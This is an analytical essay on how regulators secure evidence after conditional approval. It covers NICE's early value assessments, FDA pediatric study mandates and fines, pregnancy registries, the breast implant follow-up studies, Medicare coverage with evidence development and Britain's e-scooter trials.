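NICE's early value assessment scheme has produced detailed plans but few results. A developer has to confirm within six months that arrangements for the study are in place, report every year and submit the evidence at the end, usually after three years. If it doesn't, NICE can withdraw its recommendation. The developer would then lose NHS customers but keep the right to sell the product.

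In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) counted 21 assessments by May 2025, 19 of which had led to recommendations for more evidence. No product's evidence collection was complete when they published in October, but most of the deadlines hadn't arrived. They saw no agreed standards for data quality and no clear penalty for poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection later. One round of public funding had supported seven projects. They are informed critics, since their group at the University of Exeter carries out assessments for NICE.

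NICE's early recommendations raised fears of a repeat of what had happened with medicines. Pijeira Perez and Hughes, in *Evidence following conditional NICE technology appraisal* (2024), found widespread non-compliance with the data requests that companies had agreed to after conditional approval, and large differences in the quality of what they submitted. NICE has continued to make early recommendations. Wong and McArthur, in *Learning While Using* (2026), found that 11 of the 12 new or updated assessments in the year to June 2026 recommended at least one product while its developer gathered evidence.

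NICE got some of the evidence it wanted on the children's therapies. The OSI trial supplied the randomised comparison with routine care that NICE considered essential, and included both symptom questionnaires that NICE suggested. But it recruited families between December 2020 and August 2022, before NICE's recommendation, so the condition did not prompt the trial. The Lumi Nova data also predate the recommendation, and they lack both a comparator and NICE's preferred questionnaires. A later study, *Implementing a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, examined the introduction of Lumi Nova in economically disadvantaged areas. For OSCA, a therapy for teenagers with social anxiety, NICE listed no ongoing study in 2023.

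The three years ended in September 2026. In July NICE still recommended all four products "while evidence is being generated". It had promised to review the guidance within four years, by February 2027, but on the guidance's overview page, NICE (2023), it commits to a review only if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. Under that wording, a developer that produces no new evidence might never face a review.

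The largest gap concerns neurodivergent children, such as those with autism. NICE gave as one reason for early access that these children might prefer remote treatment. Yet it classed evidence about them as helpful rather than essential, and asked for it only from developers who expected such children to use their products. Creswell and colleagues excluded children diagnosed with autism or a learning disability from the OSI trial because they thought these conditions were likely to interfere with the treatment. NICE could therefore recommend OSI for routine use based on a good trial that contains almost no evidence about neurodivergent children.

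## Getting evidence about children, pregnant women and disabled people

The researchers who tested OSI could leave out autistic children because nobody had required evidence about them. A regulator can require such evidence, but the permit holder may struggle to get it. The groups are small, so participants are hard to find, and usage data rarely show who is pregnant or disabled. Recruitment takes longer when a parent or carer has to consent, and privacy law restricts what a company can record about people's health.

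The law can even give online services a reason not to learn their users' ages. US federal law generally requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows that the user is one. A general service that never asks users' ages avoids a burden that competitors face if they ask. European data protection law prohibits using information about people's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research under legal safeguards. A permit doesn't override these rules, so it must be possible to meet its evidence condition without breaking them.

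### Required studies in children

A 1998 FDA rule first required companies to test drugs in children. A federal court held in 2002 that the agency had exceeded its authority, and Congress restored the requirement a year later in the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA). According to *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026), the law applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, or for a new use, form, dosing regimen or way of taking an existing drug. It exempts drugs for rare diseases.

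The FDA can let a company finish the child studies after it approves the drug for adults. Adults then don't have to wait, and doctors know more about the side effects before the first child enrols. But the company already has the approval it wanted, and doctors can prescribe the drug to children in the meantime. Of 323 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2021, only 10 per cent had completed testing in children before approval, according to Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024).

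McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, examined the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. The FDA required companies to study 179 of the 552 drugs, about a third, in children. Excluding 13 drugs that companies later discontinued, they had to conduct 338 studies, of which 222 were due by the end of 2024. Companies finished 54 of these (24 per cent) by the original deadline and 122 (55 per cent) by the end of 2024. These figures are generous, because a study counted as complete once the company had submitted its report, whether or not the FDA had accepted it.

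Completion rates show little sign of improvement. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) notes that earlier research found companies had completed only about a third of PREA studies after a median of seven years. Five years after approval, companies had completed about 25 per cent of the studies for the newer group of drugs, compared with 27 per cent for drugs approved between 2007 and 2014. Completion rates for post-approval studies can be much higher, as in a different sample of 88 trials reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, where companies had completed 86 per cent.

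Companies completed 71 per cent of the studies that mainly measured how a child's body handles the drug, but only 47 per cent of those that mainly tested whether it works, which would be the most useful to parents. McGonigle and colleagues found no clear difference in completion rates between age groups, although studies of newborns might seem the hardest to run. The studies were planned to take an average of 5.6 years, so a child who was six when the drug went on sale would be nearly twelve before the results were due.

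Unfavourable findings took longer to reach doctors. When the studies led the FDA to approve a drug for children, the approval took an average of 5.7 years to appear on the label, compared with 8.3 years for a warning that the studies had shown a lack of safety or benefit. If 2,000 children a year take a drug that doesn't work for them, 16,600 will have taken it by the time the warning appears. The difference is consistent with companies hurrying to report good news and putting off bad news, but only seven drugs had unfavourable findings, and some of those companies may have spent longer trying other doses.

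Trials in children are also hard to run. There are few patients, they differ greatly by age, and several companies may compete to recruit them. Permission to sell a drug makes the required evidence harder to collect, because once a doctor can prescribe the drug, a family has less reason to join a trial in which the child might get a placebo.

European experience also suggests that the timing of child studies matters. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* covers medicines that the EU authorised for adults between 2010 and 2014. After a median of seven years, companies had completed 38 per cent of the required child studies. Studies planned to finish after authorisation were 89 per cent less likely to be complete than those planned to finish before it, partly because they had less time to finish. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving the adult product only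 once the company's child study is designed, funded and recruiting.

### Letters, extensions and the new fines

A company that expects to miss a deadline can ask for more time, and the FDA grants about 70 per cent of these requests. More than half of the 222 studies received an extension or were replaced by a study with a later deadline, which added an average of 2.9 years. The public reasons are often as vague as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". The FDA required two studies in children of rolapitant, a drug for nausea after chemotherapy, in 2015, modified them in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without a public explanation.

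If a company misses its final deadline without an extension, the FDA must send it a non-compliance letter and publish the letter with any reply. McGonigle and Bourgeois followed 137 required studies of drugs approved between 2015 and 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 of them, but the FDA sent letters about only nine. Two of the nine were later completed, and the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The FDA sent so few letters partly because it can't send one when a company misses an earlier milestone, even if it can already see that the study will be late.

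The FDA's public list, *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, has 207 entries, the latest from August 2026. Some companies complied after receiving letters. Gilead received letters about two hepatitis C drugs in May 2024, and by the end of that year the FDA had recorded both requirements as fulfilled. But Salix received four letters about Trulance, a constipation drug, between 2020 and 2024, and three weeks after the fourth, the FDA gave it an extension. The letters may have concerned different studies, but they evidently didn't get the company to finish everything on time. Several other companies never replied to their letters.

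Until 2026 the FDA had few options between sending a letter and taking very severe action when a study in children was late. It could treat the drug as misbranded and seek a seizure or an injunction, but that might deprive adults of a useful medicine. The law ruled out fines. Congress changed this in a spending act that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026. The act's FDA provisions had been stalled for years, according to Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*.

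The FDA can now seek penalties, but only if the company showed a lack of due diligence. The agency must first send the company a letter, allow 45 days for a reply and consider that reply. The due diligence test protects a company that tried hard to recruit children and failed, but it also makes the company's own account of its efforts central to the decision. A regulator using such a test should therefore require regular records of how many clinics are open and how many families have been approached. The FDA must list each penalty in its reports to Congress, with the drug, company and amount. It still can't withdraw a drug's approval over a missing child study.

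It is too early to say whether fines will work. The House of Representatives' version of the measure, in the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, allowed penalties only for failures at least 180 days after enactment, which would mean from 2 August 2026. The fines may also be challenged in court. FDA Law Blog reported in 2026 that a federal appeals court had struck down an FDA penalty in a tobacco case as unconstitutional.

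Karst, who thinks PREA can ruin a good drug by making it unprofitable, described how a company might avoid the required child studies. PREA doesn't apply to applications for generic drugs, so a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own product, give up the original approval and keep selling the same medicine. Karst knew of no company that had done this, and a company that tried it would have to generate new data for the copy. As with London's robotaxis, the gap would close if the duty applied to the product instead of the type of application.

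### Pregnancy registries and linked health records

The FDA can require a company to set up a pregnancy registry after a drug is approved. The registry enrols women who took the drug while pregnant and records how the pregnancy ended and whether the baby was healthy. Joining is usually voluntary, so registries collect data slowly.

Suppose 2,000 women a year become pregnant while taking a drug, and 3 per cent of babies not exposed to it have a major birth defect. A study needs about 760 pregnancies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling to 6 per cent. If one woman in twenty joins a pregnancy registry and a fifth of those drop out, the registry gains 80 complete records a year and reaches 760 in nine and a half years. Detecting a rise in one particular defect from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would require about 8,000 pregnancies in each group, which would take a century to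 collect at that rate.

Few women join pregnancy registries, partly because they gain nothing from joining. Someone also has to tell them about the registry, often just after they have stopped the drug because they are pregnant, and the company has little commercial reason to advertise a study of possible birth defects.

Women who volunteer for a registry may also differ from those who don't. If 50 of 1,000 pregnancies involve a birth defect, the true rate is 5 per cent. But if 10 per cent of the women with healthy babies enrol and 30 per cent of those with affected babies do, the registry will contain 95 healthy babies and 15 affected ones, a rate of 14 per cent. Enrolling women before anyone knows the outcome prevents this error, but a registry that enrols women at 12 weeks still misses earlier miscarriages.

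Linked health records avoid most of the recruitment problem. In the Nordic countries, for example, each resident has an identity number that lets researchers connect prescriptions with births. If such records captured 90 per cent of the 2,000 pregnancies each year, they would cover 760 in about five months and 8,000 in about four and a half years. The records also supply a comparison group. Ideally, this is women with the same illness who took a different drug or none, because the illness itself may affect the baby.

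Records show that a woman collected a prescription, but not that she took it. If a fifth of these women never took the drug, a true rate of 6 per cent among those who did would appear as 5.4 per cent. Many early miscarriages are also missing from the records. A registry is better for details such as the exact dose or how much a woman drank. But if a permit requires only a registry, a company can comply for a decade by keeping one open that almost nobody joins. A permit could start with a registry but set a minimum number of pregnancies to be enrolled by a certain date, and require the holder to pay for a study of linked records if enrolment falls short.

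### Finding vulnerable users without profiling everyone

Prescription records identify who received a drug. No comparable record exists for people who ride in robotaxis or talk to chatbots, so the company or a researcher has to find out which users are vulnerable.

The most tempting method, inferring from behaviour which users belong to these groups, works badly when a group is small. Suppose 2 per cent of users are pregnant, and software flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of everyone else. Only 27 per cent of the flagged users are then pregnant (1.8 out of 6.7). If a product harms 10 per cent of pregnant users and 1 per cent of others, the harm rate among flagged users will be about 3.4 per cent, which hides most of the difference. The company also has to analyse everybody's behaviour and make guesses that could endanger users if they leaked, for example to a violent partner.

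Other methods intrude less, though each misses some people.

| Method | Main source of error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Users declare a disability, pregnancy or age themselves | Some conceal it, and others don't know or don't regard themselves as disabled | The company holds sensitive facts about named users |
| Volunteers join a research panel | People who are very ill, busy or distrustful rarely join | High for each member, none for other users |
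| A trusted third party links usage to health records | Undiagnosed people and failed matches go missing | Few people see the data, but many users are in it |
| Researchers compare areas where more vulnerable people live | Differences between areas may have other causes | Very low |
| The company pays disabled people to test the product | Testers may be more skilled or better treated than ordinary users | Very low, and testers agree to it |

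Self-declaration is the cheapest method, and it works best when the answer gets the user something useful. A blind passenger will probably tick a box that makes the car announce itself, but a 12-year-old won't give a true age if the service then closes the account. The company should therefore keep questions for research separate from decisions about access, and let people decline to answer without losing anything.

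A panel is better for conditions that come and go, such as suicidal thoughts, because researchers can question its members every month and offer help. But a panel is too small to detect rare harms. If none of 500 members comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

Linkage suits rare and serious outcomes. The company sends the third party a list of users with their hours of use, and the health service sends a list of patients with their diagnoses. The third party matches the two lists, removes the names and gives researchers only tables or access to a secure computer. This keeps the company from learning who is ill and the health service from learning who uses the product. A table that shows a single pregnant user in a village could still identify her, so small counts need care. The method also requires names or other reliable identifiers, which a company doesn't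 have if people use its chatbot without an account.

Comparisons between areas can mislead even when every figure is correct. If disabled residents make 5 per cent of ride requests in one district and 15 per cent in another, and 40 per cent of their requests fail compared with 2 per cent of other residents', the overall failure rates will be 3.9 and 7.7 per cent. But the second district would also have a rate of 7.7 per cent if both groups' requests failed equally often there. Area figures are almost useless for measuring effects on pregnant women, since they live everywhere.

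Paid testing by disabled people can find faults before launch without using customer data. Twenty blind testers who each book ten rides will quickly discover that a pick-up point is impossible to find. They are less likely to discover a fault that affects only some blind people. If it affects one in twenty, all 20 testers will miss it about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), however many rides each takes. Testers should book as ordinary customers, because a company that recognises them can send its best car.

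If the main worry about a service is access, paid testing and voluntary declarations would probably be enough. Linkage intrudes more on privacy, so it is justified only when the possible harm is serious and the other methods could not detect it.

### The dispute over using people as test subjects

One objection to conditional permits is that they turn customers into research subjects. Patients asked to join a trial are told about its risks and can refuse, and an ethics committee protects their interests. Someone who buys a product sold under a conditional permit may not know that the regulator is still unsure about its effects. The objection is stronger for vulnerable users, who may be unable to judge the risk or may have no good alternative, while the company earns money from every sale.

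The opposing argument is that leaving people out of research often fails to protect them from the product. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enhance NIH-Funded Pediatric Research* (2026) describes how people have cited children's vulnerability to harm as a reason not to study them, or to wait for results from adults. It calls for ending "adults first" as the default in American publicly funded research. The PREA record supports the argument. Children take drugs that nobody has properly tested in them, and doctors learn almost nothing from each child's experience.

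Neither argument is right for every product. The health journalist Lutz quoted three valid reasons to leave children out of some research: the risks may outweigh the benefits, there may be too little evidence from adults, or it may be impossible to ensure ethical protections. These are good reasons to keep a product away from children altogether, but they do little to justify letting children use a product that was studied without them.

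The dispute over excluding these groups is therefore largely about whether the regulator can prevent use. California can fairly reliably keep unaccompanied children out of robotaxis, so excluding them protects them until better evidence exists. But a doctor can prescribe a child a drug approved only for adults, and a teenager can give a chatbot a false age. In those cases children are exposed either way, and it is clearly better to monitor the effects if the monitoring is competent.

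### Consent, stopping rules and independent review

A study that only records what happens to people needs a different kind of consent from one that changes what happens to them. A company that counts failed rides by age group exposes passengers to little risk beyond a loss of privacy. An independent ethics committee could reasonably allow that with public notice and a chance to opt out, because asking everyone for consent would lose many of the people the study most needs. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a product is an experiment, and they should agree to it explicitly rather than through a line in the terms of service.

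Children need a parent's permission to take part in a study and, when they are old enough to understand, should also agree themselves. A parent's permission may be the wrong safeguard for a 16-year-old who is using a chatbot to talk about abuse at home. In that case, an ethics committee might approve a confidential survey without it, with a trained person on hand. Someone with dementia may be able to consent on one day and not on another, so researchers should ask again during a long study and treat signs of distress as a refusal.

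Consent also has to be voluntary. Families have little reason to join a trial of a drug they can already get, so a regulator might allow children to have it only within the trial. That would speed up recruitment, but a desperate parent could hardly refuse. This restriction is easier to defend if every child eventually receives the drug and the trial determines only who gets it first.

A stopping rule states in advance how much harm will pause a study. Suppose researchers enrol 300 pregnant women and expect about 1 per cent of them to suffer a serious event even without the product. They could agree to pause after eight such events. If the true rate is 1 per cent, they will pause by mistake in only about one study in a hundred, and if the product has raised it to 4 per cent, they will pause about nine times in ten. The rule should apply to the vulnerable group separately, because eight events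 would be hard to notice in data pooled with 30,000 other users.

People who don't work for the company should apply the rule. An ethics committee can approve the study before it begins, and a separate monitoring committee can review results as they come in and decide whether to pause the study. Both committees should include people from the group concerned. A wheelchair user may object to a study that strands passengers to time how long help takes, or to a committee that stops a useful service out of excessive caution. The rule should also state whether existing users can keep using the product during a pause.

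Enrolling people in stages can reduce the risk further. A study could begin with adults, add adolescents once an agreed number of adults have used the product safely, and then add younger children. McGonigle and colleagues suggested including some groups of children in the later stages of adult studies, which would shorten the wait. The permit should set a date for each stage as well as a safety test, because without a required start date the study might never move beyond adults.

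## Choosing who runs the study

An independent committee can pause a study that is harming people, but it doesn't usually write the questions, hold the data or publish the results, so a permit has to assign those jobs to someone. The permit holder can do them itself. A regulator, or a public insurer that pays for the product, can organise one study covering every company. Or an independent body can run the study with the holder's money and data.

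| Who runs the study | Who writes the protocol | Who holds the data | Who publishes | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The permit holder | The holder, with the regulator's approval | The holder, which sends reports to the regulator | The holder, and sometimes the regulator in summary | Participants drop out, and the holder has little reason to win them back |
| A regulator or payer, for all companies | The regulator or payer, often through contractors | The contractor or registry | Usually the regulator or its contractors | Nobody pays for the study, or the decision keeps moving |
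| An independent body, funded by the holder | The body, to answer the regulator's question | The body, which receives the holder's records | The body, whatever the result | The holder delays the data, or the body wants its next contract |

### Silicone breast implants

In 1992 the FDA took silicone breast implants off the American market because their makers had not settled concerns about ruptures and leaks. Women could still get them by joining a study, for reconstruction after cancer surgery or to replace an old implant. In November 2006 the agency approved implants from two companies, Allergan and Mentor, after studies that had followed hundreds of women for three or four years. Those studies were too small to detect rare harms, so the FDA required each company to follow about 40,000 women with silicone implants for ten years. The companies had to look for cancer, suicide, problems in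 pregnancy and connective tissue diseases such as scleroderma.

The FDA (2011) explained in an update on the implants' safety that each company designed its own study. Allergan planned a control group of 19,605 women with saline implants, and later got permission to reduce it to 15,240. Mentor planned a control group of 1,000. The companies also used different enrolment criteria and defined outcomes differently, so nobody could directly compare the two products.

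Enrolment went well, but many women later stopped taking part. By March 2010 Allergan had signed up 41,342 women with silicone implants and 15,646 with saline ones, and Mentor had signed up 41,975 and 1,030. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that FDA officials said such studies should aim to keep 85 per cent of participants. The table gives the share of women with silicone implants the companies were still following. It includes two smaller sets of required studies: the "core" studies, which continued the trials from before approval, and the "adjunct" studies of women who received implants for reconstruction or replacement between 1992 and 2006. The adjunct figures come from a summary by Zuckerman (2011), a health researcher and critic of the studies.

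| Study | Allergan | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 60.5% after 2 years | 21.1% after 3 years |
| Core (715 and 1,008 women) | 66% after 10 years | 58% after 8 years |
| Adjunct | 54% after 1 year, 30% after 3, 23% after 5 | 36% after 1 year, 24% after 3, 16% after 5 |

Each company's core study kept a larger share of its participants for eight or ten years than its large study kept for two or three. If Mentor's retention rate held for everyone in its large study, about 8,800 women with silicone implants were left. A study that enrolled a little over 10,000 and kept 85 per cent of them would have ended with as many and left far less doubt about the missing women. Mentor kept an even smaller share of its control group, 9.6 per cent, or about 100 women. Finding no cases of a disease among 100 women rules out only rates above about 3 per cent.

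Women told Mentor and the FDA that they had moved house, had chosen to leave the study or could not get into its website, so some of the loss was avoidable. After Allergan let women answer online or by phone and sent them a new mailing, the number of questionnaires completed each year doubled. Zuckerman told Medical Xpress that once the FDA approves a product, its maker has "no incentive to do these required studies properly". Allergan's efforts suggest that this is too sweeping, but the company made them after follow-up rates had fallen below target.

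In Allergan's large study, 75 per cent of first-time reconstruction patients, the women who had most recently been seriously ill, were still taking part after two years, compared with 53 per cent of women who had enlarged their breasts for the first time. The FDA thought reconstruction patients might stay because they saw doctors more often. A study that recruits vulnerable people through their regular clinics could keep more of them for the same reason.

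### A smaller study and the warning letters

In August 2011 a panel of outside advisers recommended smaller studies. The FDA approved Allergan's new design four years later, according to the FDA's *Allergan MARCS-CMS 607690* (2020), a warning letter to the company. Allergan would follow 2,000 of the original participants with silicone implants and 245 with saline ones, and recruit 530 new patients with a different silicone implant, the Style 410. It chose the original participants from those who had returned every questionnaire for four years. This was a sensible way to find reliable participants, but it excluded everyone who had dropped out, including any who left because they were ill.

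Even these women often missed the physical examinations that the study required. The FDA told Allergan in 2016 that it should keep attendance above 80 per cent, and asked again in 2017 what had gone wrong. But the FDA continued to rate the study's progress as adequate on its public website until May 2020. By then the study was in its ninth year and could no longer reach its target. A woman deciding whether to have the implant can read in the published letter that follow-up was too low, but the attendance figures are blacked out.

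Allergan had also failed to recruit the 530 new patients by January 2017, and it stopped trying when it recalled its textured implants in July 2019. In the May 2020 letter, the FDA warned that it might withdraw approval. The agency had sent similar letters in March 2019 to Mentor and a third maker, Sientra, over what it called low recruitment, poor data and low follow-up rates. According to the FDA's letter, Mentor had also moved to a smaller study, with 2,518 implant patients and a control group of 300 women having other cosmetic surgery. The FDA's *Breast Implant Postmarket Safety Information* lists Mentor's case as closed in May 2023 but gives no closing date for Allergan's or Sientra's.

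### What the data could still show

Outside researchers eventually analysed the two large studies together. In *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies*, Coroneos, Selber and colleagues (2019) used data on all 99,993 women the two companies had enrolled. They compared the number of cases of various conditions with the number expected in the general population. Women with silicone implants had about eight times as many cases of Sjögren's syndrome (an immune disease that dries the eyes and mouth) as expected, seven times as many cases of scleroderma and 4.5 times as many stillbirths. The researchers found no link with suicide.

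These ratios are alarming, but they depend heavily on how researchers treat the missing women. Suppose a company enrols 40,000 women, 8,000 are still answering questionnaires, and 24 report a disease that normally affects 10 women in 10,000. If researchers divide the 24 cases by everyone enrolled, the rate is 6 in 10,000, and the implants appear to protect against the disease. If they divide by the women still answering, the rate is 30 in 10,000, and the implants appear to triple the risk. Coroneos and colleagues called their results inconclusive because they lacked records for individual patients, according to their journal's publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2018). They wanted analysts to examine such records before anyone drew firm conclusions.

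The evidence on common complications was much better. Seven years after a first breast enlargement, 11.7 per cent of women had needed another operation. The small core studies had already shown that as many as one in five women with a first enlargement, and one in two with a first reconstruction, needed an implant removed within ten years. The large studies were made large to settle whether the implants caused rare diseases, and they mostly failed to do so.

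They also provided little evidence about the rare immune-system cancer that led to the 2019 recall, which develops around some textured implants. They recorded one case among the 99,993 women. Loss to follow-up only partly explains this, since 91 per cent of the implants in Allergan's large study had smooth surfaces. Regulators learned about the cancer mainly from doctors' reports of individual cases. In October 2021 the FDA restricted sales of all breast implants to clinics that go through a checklist of risks with each patient, and required makers to put a prominent warning on the label.

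Allergan also employed two of the four people who wrote a conference summary of the large study (Singh, Picha and colleagues). Employees can report data honestly, but outsiders have little chance to spot a mistake when the same company designs the study, holds the records and helps write up the results.

### Medicare's coverage with evidence development

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, sometimes pays for a treatment only if the patient joins an approved study or registry. It calls this coverage with evidence development, and uses it partly because trials before approval tend to include few older patients with several illnesses. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, usually sets the questions and approves the studies, but companies, hospitals or medical societies have to run them and find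 the money.

The review *Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022) counted 27 such schemes between 2005 and 2022, lasting from 1 to 16 years. Only six had ended. In four, CMS judged the evidence adequate after 4 to 12 years, dropped the requirement to collect data and kept paying. In the other two, it withdrew the national policy and left regional contractors to decide what to cover. One of these, for artificial hearts, ended after 13 years and six trials, and the other, for home oxygen to treat cluster headaches, ended after ten years without anyone starting a study.

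Oxygen for headaches offered little commercial gain, so no company offered to study it. Three more schemes had no study either, although one, for Alzheimer's drugs, had only just begun. Without a study, Medicare patients can't get a treatment that may help them, whereas the holder of a conditional permit can go on selling a product that may harm its users.

Studies appeared when somebody had a strong reason to run them. A few manufacturers wanted Medicare to pay for implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, in a large new group of patients. Heart specialists wanted to know whether the devices prevented sudden death, and the American College of Cardiology's registry collected data for more than 12 years. But the registry never became part of hospitals' ordinary record-keeping, so staff had to do extra work for every patient. That gave hospitals a strong reason to leave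 once CMS, which runs Medicare, made participation optional in 2018. A regulator planning a common registry should, where possible, use data that clinics or companies already record.

None of the schemes had a fixed date for CMS to reconsider its policy. The review suggests that this made companies reluctant to pay for studies, since they could not know how long the obligation would last or what result would end it. CMS has since revised its guidance, and its summary of public comments includes requests for stronger provisions on study protocols, designs and health outcomes. CMS still starts new schemes, including one in July 2025 for repairing a leaking heart valve, according to Aetna's *Medicare coverage determinations*.

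### Britain's e-scooter trials

Britain legalised rental e-scooters in July 2020, but only in official trials, and kept private ones illegal on public roads. The government wanted evidence on whether to legalise e-scooters permanently. The Department for Transport hired Arup, an engineering firm, and NatCen, a social research institute, to evaluate all the trials, instead of asking each rental company for a study. Their report for the department, *National evaluation of e-scooter trials* (2022), covers 32 trials, 12 companies and 14.5 million trips up to the end of 2021.

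Companies had to supply data under agreements with the department. A minister said, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that a company that withheld data risked losing its permission because the department could count the failure against it. Companies sent the department basic details of each trip, such as its duration and time of day, and could give NatCen riders' contact details for surveys. In London, transport officials added their own data requirements, according to the City of London Corporation (2021).

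The companies still made some of the mistakes that a common study should prevent. Some data-sharing agreements came into force only in March 2021, after trials had begun, so about 3 per cent of the data on users' trips is missing. Two companies sent riders a survey with answers already filled in, and the evaluators discarded those responses. It helped that the evaluators were comparing data from 12 companies and had no stake in any of them.

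The evaluators estimated 13 casualties per million miles on rental e-scooters, compared with 3.9 on bicycles. They advised caution because the estimate relied on police records from six areas. Officers had no category for e-scooters and had to mention them in a free-text box. Many riders who fall off alone also never call the police. Inexperience probably accounts for part of the difference between e-scooters and bicycles. Of people who had rented an e-scooter once, 4.2 per cent reported an accident on their latest trip, compared with 1.4 per cent of those who had rented one more than 20 times. A hospital study in Liverpool found that e-scooters and bicycles caused bone, joint and muscle injuries at similar rates.

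The evaluators also surveyed riders about their injuries, but for ethical reasons they asked companies to remove anyone known to have died or been seriously hurt. The companies removed 11 people from a list of over 50,000. Since only about one rider in twenty replied, the removals hardly affected the overall accident rate. But because of them, the survey can't be used to estimate how often riders suffer serious injuries. A regulator would have to count those from hospital records.

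The most valuable findings concern people who don't ride e-scooters, whom no rental company would have found in its customer records. NatCen surveyed 3,620 residents, and 52 per cent of those who used a wheelchair, stick or other mobility aid had found an e-scooter blocking their way on the pavement, compared with 38 per cent of other residents. Some residents could not tell rental e-scooters from private ones, so these figures may overstate the problems caused by rentals. Blind and partially sighted people told interviewers that they had nearly fallen over parked e-scooters, lost track of their route or had to step into the road. Some had become reluctant to go into town.

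Some disabled people benefited from e-scooters. Among riders whose disability affected their mobility, 26 per cent had used one to get to or from a medical appointment, twice the share among all riders. A study of riders alone would have recorded this benefit but missed the blocked pavements.

The trials were due to end in November 2021, but the government has extended them five times and they now run until May 2028, nearly eight years after they began. The government said it needed the latest extension to fill "evidence gaps", including on safety, according to Road Safety GB's *Rental e-scooter trials extended to 2028* (2025). A further evaluation was due to report in 2026. The Department for Transport's *Second national evaluation of the rental e-scooter trials* (2025) says the further evaluation would examine safety and the switch from other kinds of transport in more detail, as well as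 effects on people who don't ride.

Some of these gaps are real, since travel habits changed after the pandemic. But better evidence from rental companies can't answer every question a permanent law would raise. PACTS (2022), a parliamentary advisory group on road safety, pointed out that the greater dangers come from private e-scooters, which the evaluation did not cover. Musa (2026) reported in *London’s e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending* that by September 2026 the government had promised only to legislate "when Parliamentary time allows". Two months later it opened a consultation on national rules for shared bicycles and e-bikes, including where people can park them, according to Musa's *England heads towards shared e-bike national standards* (2026). The government had not first run a national trial of shared bicycles or e-bikes, which suggests that missing evidence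 was not the only thing delaying an e-scooter law.

### Paying an independent body

Arup and NatCen were independent of the e-scooter companies, but the government chose them, paid them and set their questions. An independent body funded by permit holders could keep some distance from both the companies and the government. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has worked in roughly this way since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers.

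If a permit holder pays an outside body to run the study but can choose the researchers, approve their report or stop their funding, it has most of the control it would have over its own staff. The regulator should therefore appoint the body, and the permit should require the holder to deliver named data by fixed dates. The holder could check a draft for factual errors and personal information for, say, 30 days, but should have no right to delay the report further. It should also pay for the whole study before launch, because a company that becomes insolvent, as the maker of the migraine app sinCephalea did, can't fund years of follow-up.

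Professional bodies have interests too. When Coroneos and colleagues published their results, American plastic surgeons were working with the FDA on a National Breast Implant Registry. FORCE's *Breast cancer implant study suggests links with illness but has serious flaws* (2019) mentions the registry as a future source of data. Such a registry can cover every maker's implants under one set of definitions. But the surgeons who enter the data earn their living from the operations, so somebody else should be able to audit the records.

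Small companies would find a separate independent study expensive. If several of them sell similar products, the regulator can commission one study and charge each company in proportion to its number of users. A start-up with 2 per cent of the users would pay 2 per cent of the cost, and the researchers could compare the products directly.

### When independence is worth its cost

The earlier example comparing waiting with a conditional permit gives a rough idea of what independence is worth. With a two-year study, the permit was worth 10 + 48q, where q was the chance that someone finishes the study of a bad product and the regulator acts on it. If the holder runs the study and q is 0.5, the permit is worth 34. Suppose an independent study takes a year longer, perhaps because the regulator has to appoint researchers. The permit is then worth 10 + 42q, which is more than 34 if q is above about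 0.57. If independence raises q to 0.8, the permit is worth 43.6, a gain of 9.6 units. That is nearly as much as a good product benefits the public in a year, and independence is worth paying for if it costs less than the gain. Independence adds nothing if the regulator would not act on the result whoever produced it.

The permit holder's own data are enough when its systems record the outcome automatically and an outsider can check the records cheaply. Refused rides and waiting times meet both conditions. A robotaxi company already logs them, and a regulator can send disabled testers to book rides and compare the results with the logs. Paying researchers to count the same rides again would waste money.

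Independence matters more when researchers must keep in touch with people for years, or when someone must judge whether the product caused an illness. The permit holder can damage such a study by making too little effort, as the breast implant studies showed, and the regulator may not notice for years. An independent body is also better when the people at risk aren't customers, because the holder has no records of them and no commercial reason to look for them.

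Many permits will need both. The robotaxi company could count failed rides itself and pay into a fund that the regulator uses to commission a survey of disabled residents, including those who have never booked a ride or have stopped trying.

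## Enforcing deadlines and acting on the results

The permit holder can usually delay a study, even if someone else runs it, by recruiting slowly, withholding data or not paying. Whether it does so depends largely on money. It has a financial reason to finish if the cost of the study plus the expected loss from a bad result is less than the expected penalty for not finishing.

### Why modest fines fail

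Suppose a product makes £100 million profit a year and has five years of sales left. The required study takes two years and costs £20 million. The company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a bad result, which would end sales and cost it the last three years' profit, £300 million. Finishing the study therefore costs the company £140 million on average (20 + 0.4 × 300). If the regulator fines half of the companies that don't finish £5 million each, not finishing costs £2.5 million on average.

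A good result might win customers, which makes finishing more attractive. If it added £100 million to the last three years' profit, the expected gain would be 0.6 × £100 million, or £60 million. The net cost of finishing would then fall to £80 million, which is still 32 times the expected fine.

The company also gains financially from delay. Putting off a bad result for a year saves it £100 million, so a year's delay is worth £40 million on average across good and bad results. A fine would have to be about £110,000 a day to cancel out that gain.

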